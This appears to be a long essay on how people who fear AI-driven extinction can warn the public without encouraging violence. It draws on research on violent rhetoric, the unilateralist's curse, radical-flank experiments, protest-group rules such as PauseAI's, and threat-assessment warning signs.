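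Some readers objected that this advice looks wise only because Jesus didn't return. Some great changes do happen, and the physicists who left their universities to build the atomic bomb were right to think the work was urgent. This is a fair point about career choices but a weaker argument against saving for a pension, because someone who gives AI a 50% chance of transforming the world within twenty years also gives themselves a 50% chance of growing old in a fairly normal one.

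Yudkowsky was writing mainly for people who work on the problem, and his advice is about how to keep working without hope. The biblical advice suits a much larger audience, because almost anyone can follow it. It does little to reduce the risk, but it may prevent much of the harm people do to their own lives when they expect the end. Someone speaking to the general public should start with the biblical advice and then add something people can do about AI.

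### Whether organized groups calm people or alarm them

The obvious thing to offer is often a group to join. Supporters of peaceful campaigns such as PauseAI can argue that these groups make violence less likely, because a frightened person who joins one gets a task, company and a set of rules. Transformer reports that PauseAI doesn't allow its members to do anything illegal. Felix de Simone, an organizer at PauseAI's American branch, describes the job as channelling the public's existing support for a pause "into action". PauseAI's moderators also issued warnings on the server where Moreno-Gama posted, and nobody would have been there to do that if he had been brooding alone.

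Critics can reply that the same groups gather frightened people and alarm them further. A member may hear about extinction every day from people who are all convinced of it. As a movement grows, its organizers lose control over what individuals do in its name. Kirchner, for example, helped found an explicitly nonviolent group. Small actions can also be frustrating. Trazzi had been to a short PauseAI protest and wanted to do something harder to ignore. He chose a fast, which put nobody else at risk, but another frustrated protester might choose something that does.

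Neither side can prove its case, because people who join differ from those who don't, and nobody knows what the members would have done otherwise. But the two arguments are mostly about different people. Someone who is already frightened and alone probably gains from joining a group with clear rules, while someone who had barely thought about AI may become more afraid. Organizers can therefore welcome people who are already worried without trying to make everyone else as worried as possible.

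### Rewriting a warning

Here is a warning that offers no action:

> AI will probably kill everyone within ten years. The companies won't stop, and nobody in power is listening.

If the speaker believes that the danger is this high, the rewritten version has to keep it that high. What it can add is the condition behind the estimate and some actions of honest size:

> I think AI will probably kill everyone within ten years if companies keep building it the way they are now. They could still change course, and governments could make them. If you want to help, you can write to your representative this week and ask them to support independent safety tests for the most powerful systems. Your letter almost certainly won't decide anything by itself, but many letters might. If you'd like to do more, you can join a peaceful campaign or help with research that needs people. You don't have to give your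 life to this. You can keep your job or your degree, and keep seeing your friends. It isn't up to you alone, and being afraid doesn't give anyone the right to hurt people.

The speaker mainly asks for one letter, because fear appeals work better for one-time actions than for repeated ones. Naming a week and a specific demand gives people the start of a plan. Saying that the letter won't decide anything may lead a few people not to write, but someone who expects one letter to matter a lot will soon be disappointed, and may conclude that lawful action is useless.

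Some speakers privately think that none of this will work. They shouldn't claim more than they believe, and a listener would probably notice if they did. They can still say, "I think this would help a little, and I don't know of anything better."

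## Describing AI developers and rejecting violence

Most warnings about AI name or imply who is creating the danger. This is necessary because particular companies decide what to build, and voters need to know who made which decisions. But how a speaker describes developers may affect whether some listeners think it is acceptable to hurt them.

### Fighting words

Before the 2010 US midterm elections, the political scientist Nathan Kalmoe ran three experiments on violent metaphors, which he published as *Fueling the Fire* (Kalmoe, 2014). Participants read one of two versions of campaign advertisements, in which a candidate would either "work" or "fight" for voters. The violent words were mild, and the advertisements didn't target any person or group. Participants then said whether they agreed with statements such as "The worst politicians should get a brick through the window".

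*Violent political rhetoric fuels violent attitudes* (Wadley, 2011) describes Kalmoe's experiments with 412 adults, 512 adults and 384 college students. In all three, violent wording increased support for political violence among people with aggressive personalities, who said things like "given enough provocation, I may hit a person". In the second, the effect was large among aggressive young adults, and Kalmoe found no significant effect on anyone else.

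Kalmoe measured attitudes and did not test whether anyone became more likely to act. The effects also appeared in small subgroups. If a fifth of the 412 adults counted as aggressive, only about 40 would have read each version. Finding the same pattern in three samples is somewhat reassuring, but the size of the effect remains very uncertain.

Personality mattered far more than wording. Kalmoe reports in Good Authority's *A surprising number of Americans endorse violence against the government. Here's why* (2015) that the most aggressive people were 32 points more likely to support political violence than the least aggressive. People who doubted that elections make the government listen were 12 points more likely to support it than those most confident in elections. This finding fits better than the pooled radicalization studies with the idea that people turn to violence when they feel unheard,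 though it too is only a correlation.

Aggressive metaphors may also drive away the people a campaign most needs. Kalmoe (2017) found that they made strong partisans with aggressive personalities more inclined to take part in politics, and strong partisans with gentle personalities less inclined. A campaign that declares "war on the labs" could therefore end up with more aggressive members. It could instead say that it is working for a law, without leaving out anything true.

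### Calling someone a murderer

Kalmoe's advertisements didn't accuse anyone, so they are weak evidence about labels such as "murderer". The closest research is on dehumanization, or seeing people as less than fully human. Many people assume that violence depends on it, and that speakers can avoid the danger by not calling anyone vermin or a monster.

*Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence* (Rai, Valdesolo and Graham, 2017) found that the effect of dehumanization on violence depends on the motive. In some of the experiments, people imagined harming a stranger either for money or because the stranger had behaved immorally. Dehumanizing descriptions made people more willing to harm the stranger for money, but no more willing to harm him as punishment. A replication reported in 2024 succeeded. As Behavioral Scientist's *Our Enemies Are Human. That's Why We Want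 To Kill Them* explains, people who want to punish someone need to see a victim who can think, feel and deserve punishment.

Other evidence suggests the opposite. *The Roles of Dehumanization and Moral Outrage in Retributive Justice* reports that people who felt more outrage at an offender also saw him as less human, and that those who saw him as less human wanted harsher sentences. *Dehumanization and mass violence*, a study of Nazi propaganda, reports that little evidence links dehumanization to mass killing. These studies measured different things, from imagined harm to prison terms, and none tested what happens when a speaker calls an executive a murderer.

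If Rai and colleagues are right, though, the label "murderer" is worrying because it describes a person who understands what he is doing and deserves to suffer for it, not because it dehumanizes him. Like Kirchner's comparison of OpenAI's work to murder, the label can also make force seem justified.

Mowshowitz thinks AI will probably kill everyone if companies continue as they are. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he nonetheless asks people to stop using the labels "murderers", "evil", "mass murderer" and "child murderer", and to stop saying that the companies brought violence on themselves. He asks this "even if you think that the statements involved are accurate", which seems to conflict with the duty to warn truthfully.

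In practice there is little conflict, because calling AI developers murderers is usually inaccurate. In ordinary speech, a murderer has killed someone, normally on purpose. AI developers have not killed everyone and do not intend to, and many of them believe they are making the world safer. Some legal systems count extreme recklessness that causes a death as murder, and a campaigner might argue that building superintelligence would qualify. That campaigner can still call the developers "extremely reckless" instead, since that is the actual accusation and listeners can weigh it against the evidence.

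The labels are also applied to people who don't build AI. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, has complained about being called a murderer and a traitor. According to The AI Daily Brief, he thinks some campaigners' condemnations of violence sound as insincere as the disclaimer "this is not financial advice". Ball is a political opponent of these campaigners, but someone who heard both the insult and the condemnation could reasonably wonder which one was sincere.

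### Severe criticism without a target

None of this requires politeness. Mowshowitz considers it entirely acceptable to call the creation of minds more powerful than humans an existential threat, or to say that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies, provided the speaker believes it. He distinguishes these claims about cause and effect from calling anyone who tries to build superintelligence a mass murderer. The table applies this distinction to three invented cases.

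| Subject | Invites an attack | Severe and fair |
|---|---|---|
| **A decision** | "They've signed your children's death warrant." | "They released this model before the outside testers had finished. That was reckless, and the board should have to explain it in public." |
| **A company** | "This company must be stopped by any means." | "This company says its product could kill everyone, and it has no plan to prevent that. The government shouldn't let it train a bigger model." |
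| **An executive** | "He is a mass murderer." | "He asked the Senate for regulation and then paid lobbyists to kill the bill. He should resign." |

Each sentence in the last column contains a claim that readers can check and a demand for a lawful remedy. The executive could lose his job and reputation, which is a severe enough penalty. An angry listener who wants to act can appeal to a board or a government, or support a bill. The sentences in the middle column give that listener nothing to do except hate or hurt someone.

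Criticism of executives should stick to what they did in their jobs. Details about their homes, families and daily routines add nothing to it, and as the sabotage manual of the 1980s showed, including "names and addresses" can turn a complaint into a threat.

It also helps to explain how much one executive controls. Yudkowsky (2026) points out in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that if the head of Google DeepMind tried to shut it down, Google would fire and replace him. Blaming the whole AI race on one villain therefore misdescribes the problem. But treating executives as powerless would be just as wrong, since they still choose whether to publish safety tests and what to tell legislators.

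Some people worry that hostility could increase the danger from AI. *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* suggests that enmity may lead to conflict and then catastrophe, but acknowledges that it is hard to judge how much any one statement contributes. The possible harm is a fair reason to leave out insults, but it is too uncertain to be a good reason for withholding true criticism.

### The argument from extinction to violence

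Even a speaker who insults nobody will face the objection that believing AI threatens extinction logically requires violence. Mowshowitz collected many versions of this objection after the attack on Altman's home, including taunts from people who want AI to advance faster. The AI Daily Brief describes a longer version, in which an essayist asked what moral framework lets someone who believes in an existential threat do no more than write op-eds.

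Set out in full, the argument needs something like these premises:

1. AI will probably kill everyone unless someone stops the people building it.
2. When enough lives are at stake, any act that reduces the danger is justified, including violence.
3. Violence against the people building AI would reduce the danger.
4. A person who thinks so can rely on their own judgement about it.
5. No lawful action could do the job instead.
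6. Therefore, anyone who accepts the first premise should support violence or commit it.

Most critics argue that people who warn of extinction but condemn violence must be lying about either the belief or the condemnation. Others conclude that nobody should be allowed to state the belief. Yudkowsky ridicules this second argument because whether a machine can kill everyone doesn't depend on whether someone might use the claim to argue for violence.

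The argument for violence fails if any of its premises about justification, effect, judgement or lawful alternatives is false. A person can therefore be certain that AI will kill everyone and still reject violence without contradicting themselves.

History also suggests that sincere fear rarely leads people to conclude that violence is justified. Yudkowsky gives the example of the generation after 1945, many of whom expected nuclear weapons to spread and eventually be used. They worked on treaties rather than attacking the owners of uranium mines, and far fewer countries have nuclear weapons today than pessimists then expected. Similarly, most people who believe that abortion kills children condemn attacks on doctors, and few of their opponents conclude from this that they are insincere.

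### Limits on what people may do to each other

The premise that high stakes justify anything conflicts with most people's morality. On their view, a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient to save five others with the organs. People have a right not to be attacked, even when attacking them would save more lives.

Some philosophers think such limits give way when the stakes are high enough, and no stakes are higher than extinction. This is the best defense of the argument, but even these philosophers would want to be nearly certain that the act was necessary and that nothing less extreme would work. Nobody can be that certain about AI. Forecasters who study it full time have changed their predicted dates by years within months, and researchers with the same evidence disagree about whether the danger is 5% or 95%.

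In most legal systems, the right to defend others would not cover violence against AI developers either, because it allows force only against an imminent attack and only when there is no reasonable alternative. Someone training an AI model is not attacking anyone in this sense, and people who object can turn to courts, elections and regulators. These may be slow, and a commenter on Yudkowsky's post asked what should happen "when the Law refuses to act". But people who lose a vote have still had a say, and a rule that let them use force after losing would let every side do the same.

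### Ten mistakes in ten thousand

People's judgement is especially unreliable when they think they have found an exception to a moral rule. Yudkowsky argued in a 2008 essay, *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, that human brains evolved to produce convincing reasons for seizing power or breaking rules, and that these reasons feel just like good ones. Someone who finds a convincing argument for doing something terrible should therefore distrust it.

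This would be a problem even if everyone were unbiased. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group in which any member can take some drastic step alone. All of them want what is best for everyone, and each independently estimates the step's net benefit. Some estimates will be too high and others too low. Since it takes only one person to act, the outcome depends on whoever overestimates the benefit most rather than on the group's average estimate.

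If each of N people has a probability p of wrongly judging a harmful act to be good, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. In one of the paper's examples, p is about 16%, so with only four people the chance that at least one makes the mistake is about 50%.

Suppose 10,000 people believe AI may kill everyone, and each has a 0.1% chance of wrongly concluding that some drastic act is justified. Although these are very sensible people, on average ten of them will make that mistake.

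| Each person's chance of the mistake | Average number who make it | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|---|
| **1 in 1,000** | 10 | 99.995% |
| **1 in 10,000** | 1 | 63% |
| **1 in 100,000** | 0.1 | 10% |

The last column assumes that people make their mistakes independently. But they read the same blogs and talk to each other, so their mistakes will tend to cluster. Clustering changes the chance that at least one person makes the mistake, but not the average number who do. Most people who approve of violence never commit any, so ten people reaching the wrong conclusion doesn't mean ten attacks.

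The ten should treat their small number as strong evidence that they are mistaken, though each will probably feel that they have seen something the others are too timid to admit. If the act really were justified, and half of such sensible people would recognize this on reflection, about 5,000 of them would have reached the same view.

A flat rule against private violence works better than judging each case or making an exception for real emergencies, because a person can follow it without first working out whether the world is ending. These ten have already thought about their cases and come to the wrong answer, and they are exactly the people who would believe they were in a real emergency. The rule could in principle forbid an act that would have been right, but nobody can tell that case from the ten mistaken ones at the time, and everyone else bears the consequences of the mistakes.

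Bostrom and colleagues suggest several ways for people to correct for the unilateralist's curse, including deferring to existing institutions such as laws. They sum up this approach as "comply in action, defy in thought". Someone who fears extinction and thinks the law on AI is hopelessly weak can say so as loudly as they like while still obeying it.

The obvious objection is that many people who defied their peers turned out to be right. The paper discusses Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes the philosophers' admission that history doesn't clearly support their principle. Applied to everything, the principle might also have kept Coxon from publishing his warning.

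But this objection applies to general conformity, not to a rule against violence. Other people can answer Coxon if he is wrong, which they cannot do with an attack. The philosophers also consider giving a say to everyone an act would affect, rather than only to those able to carry it out. Ellsberg might well have won a vote of the American public, but someone planning to attack AI developers has no reason to think the public would approve.

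The same reasoning counts against AI companies. Suppose ten firms could build superintelligence and nine decide that it is too dangerous. If the tenth is more optimistic and goes ahead, it has decided for everyone on earth. Campaigners can make this criticism as harshly as they like, and it leads naturally to a demand for a law that binds all ten firms.

### Lawful force and the *TIME* article

Many people believe that Yudkowsky has called for violence. In a March 2023 article in *TIME*, he proposed an international ban on training the most powerful AI systems. He wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country defied the ban, and should accept some risk of nuclear war to enforce it.

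Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*, a hostile essay published later that year, treated this as proof that extreme measures were becoming respectable among people who fear AI. Critics often shorten the proposal to "bomb datacenters", or even "nuke" them. Yudkowsky says he used neither phrase and meant conventional weapons. People still argue about the 2023 wording, and Liron Shapira hosted a debate about it on his podcast days after the attack on Altman's home.

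In his 2026 post, Yudkowsky admits that his proposal involves force, as every law does. But unlike private violence, he says, lawful force is "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". People who pay their taxes know that nobody will shoot them over taxes. Under a ban, Altman would know exactly what he must not build and would have nothing to fear if he didn't build it. Someone threatened with private attacks can't know who might attack or what would satisfy the attackers.

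This difference rebuts the premise that private violence is the only option left, because anyone who thinks a ban is necessary can campaign for one. It also explains why someone who supports police and armies can condemn vigilantes without hypocrisy.

Commenters found weak points in it, however. One argued that force is legitimate when it follows public rules, and that states don't always follow them. He said Parliament had a better claim than the king to be upholding the law in the English Civil War. A Russian reader wrote that some governments deliberately pass laws that everyone breaks, so that nobody can avoid punishment. Both are right that force isn't lawful just because a state uses it. But neither point justifies violence by a lone attacker, who follows no public rules and answers to no one.

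An airstrike on another country is also harder to defend than an arrest. If that country never signed the treaty, it never accepted the rule, and bombing it looks more like war than law enforcement. Under the UN Charter, a country may normally use force abroad only in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. A person can support an AI treaty and still think this part of the proposal is wrong.

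Yudkowsky has also made remarks that blur his own distinction. Truthdig quotes his answer to a hypothetical question about bombing the virus laboratory in Wuhan in 2019. He thought there was about a 50% chance that the laboratory had caused the pandemic, and said he would probably bomb it if he could do so secretly. Although the question was hypothetical, the act he described was private violence. He has since withdrawn and apologized for a different remark, about a treaty under which the United States and China would use nuclear weapons.

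He defends his plain language about airstrikes by arguing that wars often start when one country misunderstands what another will do. That is a good reason for diplomats to be blunt. But an article for the general public should say who may use force in the same sentence that mentions it, just as it should state a probability and its condition together. It could say, "The governments that sign would have to enforce the treaty, in the last resort with their armed forces, and nobody else may use force at all."

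### What violence does to a cause

Yudkowsky also argues that violence would not reduce the danger. He says that stopping superintelligence requires rules that apply in every country, and that private attacks cannot create those rules and turn the public against the people asking for them. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* adds that companies would probably respond to attacks with more secrecy, cancelling outside audits and treating internal critics as security risks.

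The best-known research on whether violent or nonviolent campaigns work better is *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. They compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that 53% of the nonviolent ones succeeded, against 26% of the violent ones. They argue that this is mainly because many more people will join a peaceful campaign, including the old, the cautious and those with children. Large numbers make it harder for a government to keep the loyalty of its police, soldiers and officials.

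These figures, which campaigners against AI often cite, fit AI badly. The campaigns in the study wanted to overthrow a government, end an occupation or gain independence. People who fear extinction want a particular policy, and they need it in several countries at once. A safety bill can pass without any police force changing sides. Nonviolent campaigns may also have been more common where success was already more likely, and Chenoweth has since reported that the success rates of both violent and nonviolent campaigns fell sharply after 2010. The study compared mass movements, so it contains little about a peaceful movement with one violent sympathizer.

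Experiments on public opinion offer somewhat closer evidence. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post cited a 2021 meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues, in which people read about violent or nonviolent protests. Nonviolent protest increased support for the cause by 0.25 standard deviations, while violent protest had no clear effect (−0.04, with a confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.12). In six experiments described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, people identified less with a movement after reading about extreme protests.

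A radical flank, the part of a movement that uses more extreme tactics than the rest, could still make the moderates look reasonable by comparison, or it could discredit the whole movement. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested this with 2,772 people in two experiments, one on animal rights and one on climate change.

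In the animal rights experiment, people first read about a group whose tactics were either peaceful or radical. The radical group blocked traffic and poured blood and entrails over meat trucks, and some of its activists advocated violence against farmers. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group. People who had read about radical tactics supported the moderate group slightly more, by about 0.14 standard deviations. The effect was the same size in the climate experiment. Radical goals made no difference to support for the moderate group.

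In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics reduced support for the radical group by about half a standard deviation, more than three times what the moderate group gained. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports two further experiments. In one, a radical flank increased support for moderates, and in the other it only reduced support for the radicals.

It would be a serious mistake to conclude that an attack might help people who warn about AI. Simpson and colleagues had participants read descriptions of two clearly separate groups minutes apart, and they acknowledge that this makes a contrast between the groups more likely. They also note that a movement's opponents may try to tie its moderates to its radicals. Opponents can easily do this to people who warn of extinction from AI, because a lone attacker has no group of his own and may repeat the moderates' warnings.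 Pouring blood on a truck is also far less violent than trying to kill someone at home.

### Why "it wouldn't work" is not enough

The radical flank experiments show the weakness of rejecting violence only because it harms the cause. Unlike a moral objection, that position depends on experimental results, so anyone who holds it has to reconsider it whenever a new study comes out. It also leaves each listener free to decide that the evidence doesn't apply to his own plan, and the listeners with the worst judgement are the most likely to do so.

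Audiences also notice whether a writer rejects violence as wrong or as ineffective. Yudkowsky spends most of his post on why violence would fail, calling this the one analysis that "answers for all". A commenter explained that such essays make people uneasy because someone who argues at length that terrorism is ineffective, instead of simply calling it wrong, seems to have left ordinary morality behind, and nobody can be sure what clever argument will persuade them next. The commenter also suggested that ordinary morality matters most in an emergency, because that is when people most need to trust each other.

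Mowshowitz says nearly everybody agrees that violence is immoral, so people naturally spend their time on the less obvious point that it is also ineffective. He thinks critics exploit this emphasis unfairly. Yudkowsky has in fact referred critics to his essay on why ends don't justify means. A speaker can avoid the dispute by adding, as Mowshowitz does, that violence "would be immoral even if it were effective."

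The strategic argument is still worth making, because someone who has convinced himself that morality no longer applies may listen to nothing else. It should come second, and it should describe the damage without promising that violence can never achieve anything, since a listener who thinks of a counterexample may discard the rest. The moral part should be short and have no exceptions:

> It's wrong to attack or threaten people in order to stop AI, even if it would help and however much danger we're in. None of us can trust ourselves to decide alone that we're the exception. Violence also hurts the people who are trying to get good laws passed, because it makes other people afraid of them.

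## Running communities and noticing danger signs

People who want to do something about AI risk often join a group, such as a local campaign, a shared house or a chat server. The organizers influence how easily members can disagree, leave or ask for help. They may also be the first to notice that a member is in trouble or planning to hurt someone.

### Structures that may protect a group

Researchers usually study why groups become violent, but *The internal brakes on violent escalation* (Busher, Holbrook and Macklin, 2018) examines how members restrain each other. It covers British and international jihadists, the British far right in the 1990s, and the British animal liberation movement, and identifies times when members warned against more violence, tried to stop it or punished it afterwards. The animal activists, who thought they were witnessing killing on a huge scale, are the closest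 parallel to people who fear AI. Some destroyed property and intimidated people, but they very rarely attacked anyone. The study describes these restraints but does not test how well they work.

Ozy Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* covers groups closer to AI safety. Brennan interviewed ten people connected with groups in the rationalist community, which formed around Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning. The interviewees were unusually frank because Brennan belongs to that community and knew many of them, but this also means Brennan is not a detached observer.

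The table shows what kind of evidence supports each structure. "Comparative research" means comparisons of a handful of groups, so the evidence is modest even for the best-supported structures.

| Structure | How it would help | Support |
|---|---|---|
| **Several leaders whom members can contradict** | One person's crisis or bad judgment doesn't take the whole group with it | Comparative research |
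| **Family, friends and work outside the group** | Outsiders notice changes, and the member has more to lose | Comparative research and radicalization studies |
| **Cheap exit** | People can leave before things get worse, so leaders have to treat them well | Comparative research |
| **Visible dissent about the risk itself** | Frightened members see that informed people are less sure | Judgment alone |
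| **Limits on shared housing and dependence** | A member who objects doesn't risk losing a home, a job and friends at once | Judgment alone, informed by interviews |
| **Care for distressed members** | Someone notices despair early and offers help | Radicalization studies, weakly |

Having several leaders helps only if members hear them disagree. Brennan describes how the leader of one group, Black Lotus, dealt with a follower who objected to his behaviour. The leader would consult a few other followers, and if three thought he was wrong and one thought he was right, he would send the one who agreed with him to talk to the objector.

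Busher and colleagues note that members sometimes restrain a group by threatening to leave if violence increases. The threat is believable only from someone who could leave without losing too much. But making it easy to leave can also cause a problem, because if the most cautious members go first, fewer people remain to challenge the rest. Organizers can reduce this problem by asking people why they are leaving and staying in touch with them.

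The clearest example of dependence in Brennan's interviews is Leverage Research, whose researchers lived together and mostly dated each other. The organization provided their meals and transport, looked after them in mental health crises and handled their mail. Some felt helpless when they left. Its teams also kept their work secret from one another, so the healthier teams couldn't check what the others were doing. Former members didn't blame any single wrongdoer. Brennan advises people to keep their work, housing and therapy separate. A group in an expensive city can still help members with rent, but a member's manager shouldn't also be their landlord.

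Groups that work on a practical, external task seem to have done better. At Leverage, teams with real-world goals, such as creating a cryptocurrency, were healthier than those that spent ten hours at a time examining each other's psychology. This is encouraging for campaigns, which have practical work such as reading bills and visiting legislators.

Caring for distressed members is worthwhile in itself, but the radicalization studies give only weak reason to think it prevents violence. Brennan describes people who believe AI will cause extinction but lack the skills to work on preventing it. They drift between badly run projects or join any group that will accept them. Organizers can be honest with newcomers about their chances of getting a job in AI safety and avoid treating every other career as pointless.

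Most of Brennan's interviewees thought beliefs did more damage than isolation or manipulation. They blamed the Zizians' violence mainly on the group's rule about never giving in to threats, which isolation made more believable. If they are right, a group needs a flat rule against violence as well as good structures.

### Agreement and dissent

Dissent about the risk is hard to encourage in a group that exists because its members think AI may kill everyone. Some people in AI safety complain that much of the field shares one narrow worldview, in which extremely powerful AI is coming soon and everything else matters mostly in relation to it. People who find this worldview convincing join the field, rise to senior positions and fund work that fits it, and newcomers then absorb it. Anyone who disagrees can come to seem uninformed, biased or too frightened to face the truth. This is an impression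 rather than a measurement, and others say their colleagues are much less certain and also worry about war and pandemics.

Distrust of outside experts can make the problem worse. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew people in both Leverage and the Zizians, told Brennan that people who distrust these experts still hand over their thinking to others, "but not to the typical authorities".

Campaigners can reply that a committed group needs agreement. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, told Transformer that the climate movement can contain very different groups, using very different tactics, because they all want to slow and reverse warming. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved into AI safety, fears that an alliance with everyone who dislikes AI would bring in passionate people who badly misunderstand the problem.

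Members of a campaign have to agree on what they want, but they don't need to agree on the probability or date of extinction. PauseAI's values include "Diversity in risks, uniformity in desires", meaning that people may join for different reasons if they all want a pause. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% can campaign beside someone who puts it at 90%. PauseAI also asks members to accept that they may be wrong about how to prevent the risks, though it doesn't mention that they may be wrong about how large the risks are. Leaders could make doubt about the size of the risks acceptable by publishing their own differing estimates and inviting a sceptic to speak. A member whose estimate falls should be able to say so without losing friends.

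### What PauseAI and Stop AI do

PauseAI and Stop AI both reject violence, but only Stop AI, which calls itself a "non-violent civil resistance organization", is willing to break the law. According to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026), Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's separate American organization, expelled two men because they wanted to break the law, and they went on to found Stop AI.

PauseAI US explained its rules in November 2025, after WIRED reported that a threat had led OpenAI to keep employees inside its offices. Volunteers sign an agreement to remain nonviolent and obey the law. Organizers consult the authorities before a protest and reject signs that show blood or that someone could read as a threat, even a figurative one. Under PauseAI's *Protesters Code of Conduct*, protesters also promise to report threatening behaviour to organizers or the police, and to talk about solutions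 rather than doom. PauseAI's *Code of Conduct* bans threats, including threats made by publishing someone's private information.

The attack on Altman's home showed how PauseAI and Stop AI moderate their forums. PauseAI says in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that none of Moreno-Gama's messages explicitly called for violence, but that moderators warned him about one they found ambiguous. They banned him after the attack. A moderator then began deleting his messages, as PauseAI normally does after a ban, but stopped when the group realized that investigators might need them. Stop AI says he asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, was told firmly that it would, and never posted there again.

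Stop AI removed both founders in 2025 and had five co-leaders by April 2026. PauseAI's *Organization* now lists three paid executives, a board and an advisory council of experienced volunteers for its global body. An older version of the page describes volunteer teams and national groups but no executive team. A clearer hierarchy makes it easier to know who should receive a warning, though it also gives a few people more power. PauseAI's advisory council follows the principle of "disagree and commit", so members may argue until the executives decide and must then respect the decision. That is reasonable for choosing a campaign theme but would be dangerous for a worry about someone's safety, which any member should be free to raise again after a leader has dismissed it.

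PauseAI's *Safeguarding Protocol* is the most detailed of these documents, but it has two gaps. It lists the independent contact for members' complaints about leaders only as "to be confirmed". It also deals mostly with harm to members, such as harassment. It allows PauseAI to contact the police when there is a risk of serious harm, but it has no step for warning an outsider whom a member may attack.

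Climate activists who accept Extinction Rebellion's *Rebel Agreement* (2024) commit to nonviolence and agree not to talk to the police unless trained to do so. The police rule protects people who risk arrest for civil disobedience, but a frightened young member could take it as a reason to keep quiet about a friend's violent plans. Any group with such a rule should add an exception for when someone's life is in danger.

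Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who criticizes both groups, told Goldman that apocalyptic rhetoric alone can radicalize "young, anxious followers". If she is right, a ban on violent talk deals with only part of the problem, and moderators need to look out for members who express dread as well as those who make threats.

### Leakage and other warning behaviours

Threat assessment means judging whether a particular person may be planning an attack, and preventing it. *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings* explains that assessors look at what people do and say rather than what kind of people they are. Because assessors start with something that has already caused concern, they avoid some of the problems of searching a whole population for rare attackers.

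*Assessing the threat of lone-actor terrorism* (Guldimann and Meloy, 2020) describes the TRAP-18, a tool that forensic psychologist J. Reid Meloy developed for professionals. It includes eight warning behaviours that may show that an attack is getting closer. The examples in the table are invented.

| Warning behaviour | Meaning | Example in an AI group |
|---|---|---|
| **Pathway** | Researching, planning or preparing an attack | Tries to find out when an executive leaves home |
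| **Fixation** | Growing preoccupation with a person or cause while work and friendships fall apart | Loses a job after posting about one company every night |
| **Identification** | Seeing oneself as a warrior or admiring past attackers | Uses an attacker's photograph as a profile picture |
| **Novel aggression** | A first act of violence, often to test oneself | Beats up a stranger, having never hurt anyone |
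| **Energy burst** | A sudden increase in activity related to the target | Visits a company's office four times in a week |
| **Leakage** | Telling a third party about an intention to harm a target | Tells a friend, "I'm going to burn their office down" |
| **Last resort** | Believing that violence is necessary and must happen now | Writes that there is no other way and no time left |
| **Direct threat** | Threatening the target or the police | Emails an executive a death threat |

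The other ten items are longer-term characteristics, such as a grievance, a failed career plan, a mental disorder, or rejection by a group the person wanted to join. Under Meloy's working rule, a case with one warning behaviour needs active management, while a case with only longer-term characteristics needs just monitoring. Many harmless people who worry about AI have strong beliefs, spend their evenings in online forums and have failed to get the job they wanted. Untrained people shouldn't use the tool to assess anyone, but the eight behaviours can help an organizer decide when to call someone who is trained.

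In a study of 111 lone attackers in the United States and Europe, pathway behaviour, fixation, identification and leakage were each present in at least 77% of cases. Because the study included only attackers, it can't show how often people with these signs go on to attack. A smaller study compared 30 violent American anti-government extremists with 28 who had committed only nonviolent crimes, and several of the signs were clearly more common in the violent group. Meloy helped run much of the research on his own tool, and he and Guldimann say it needs more independent testing.

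People who hear a warning often explain it away. *Teacher and Peer Responses to Warning Behavior in 11 School Shooting Cases* reports that German pupils took a threat less seriously when they doubted the person could carry it out, assumed there were no weapons, or thought there was plenty of time. One pupil had never imagined a classmate would make Molotov cocktails by herself. Because the pupils didn't pass on what they knew, nobody watched the classmate or offered help. Stop AI's members similarly reassured themselves about Kirchner because they believed he had no weapon and was not an immediate threat.

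Some attackers reveal almost nothing early enough for anyone to stop them. *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack* describes how the man who murdered eleven people in Pittsburgh in 2018 posted less during the preceding week, stopped posting the day before, and announced his intention about a minute before he went in. An organizer who waits for an explicit statement may therefore act too late. But silence alone is very weak evidence of danger, since most people who stop posting have just lost interest.

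### Despair, angry speech and intent

A member who writes "There's no point in finishing my degree" is expressing despair. Someone should talk with them privately and, if they sound hopeless about living, ask directly whether they are thinking of suicide. Asking doesn't put the idea into a person's head.

"These executives are monsters and I hope they lose everything" is angry speech. A moderator should object to it and may remove it, but it contains no plan. Signs of intent concern what the speaker might do, and they include a target, a time, a method, preparations or a goodbye. A person can be angry, sad and intent on violence at once, and someone who expects to die in an attack may sound more sad than angry.

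*Leaking in Intimate Partner Homicide* uses "leakage" for communicating a plan, and the broader term "leaking" to also cover violent fantasies and approval of earlier attacks. An organizer could respond to the broader signs by talking to the person, and to a stated plan by calling the police.

Many messages don't fit neatly into any of these categories. In December 2025 Moreno-Gama wrote on PauseAI's server, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." This looks ominous after the attack, but someone inviting people to a demonstration could have written the same words. A moderator who sees such a message can ask the writer what they have in mind.

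### What to do about a worrying person

The first steps here follow PauseAI's protocol, and the later ones fill its gaps.

1. If anyone may be in immediate danger, call the emergency services before telling anyone in the group.
2. Save the person's exact words, with the date, the username and a link. Do this before anyone deletes the message.
3. Tell the group's named contact. Don't investigate or search the person's accounts, and don't promise anyone complete secrecy.
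4. Have at least two people decide what to do, including one who isn't a close friend of the person.
5. If it seems safe, ask someone the person trusts to talk to them. Open questions such as "What happened then?" work better than accusations.
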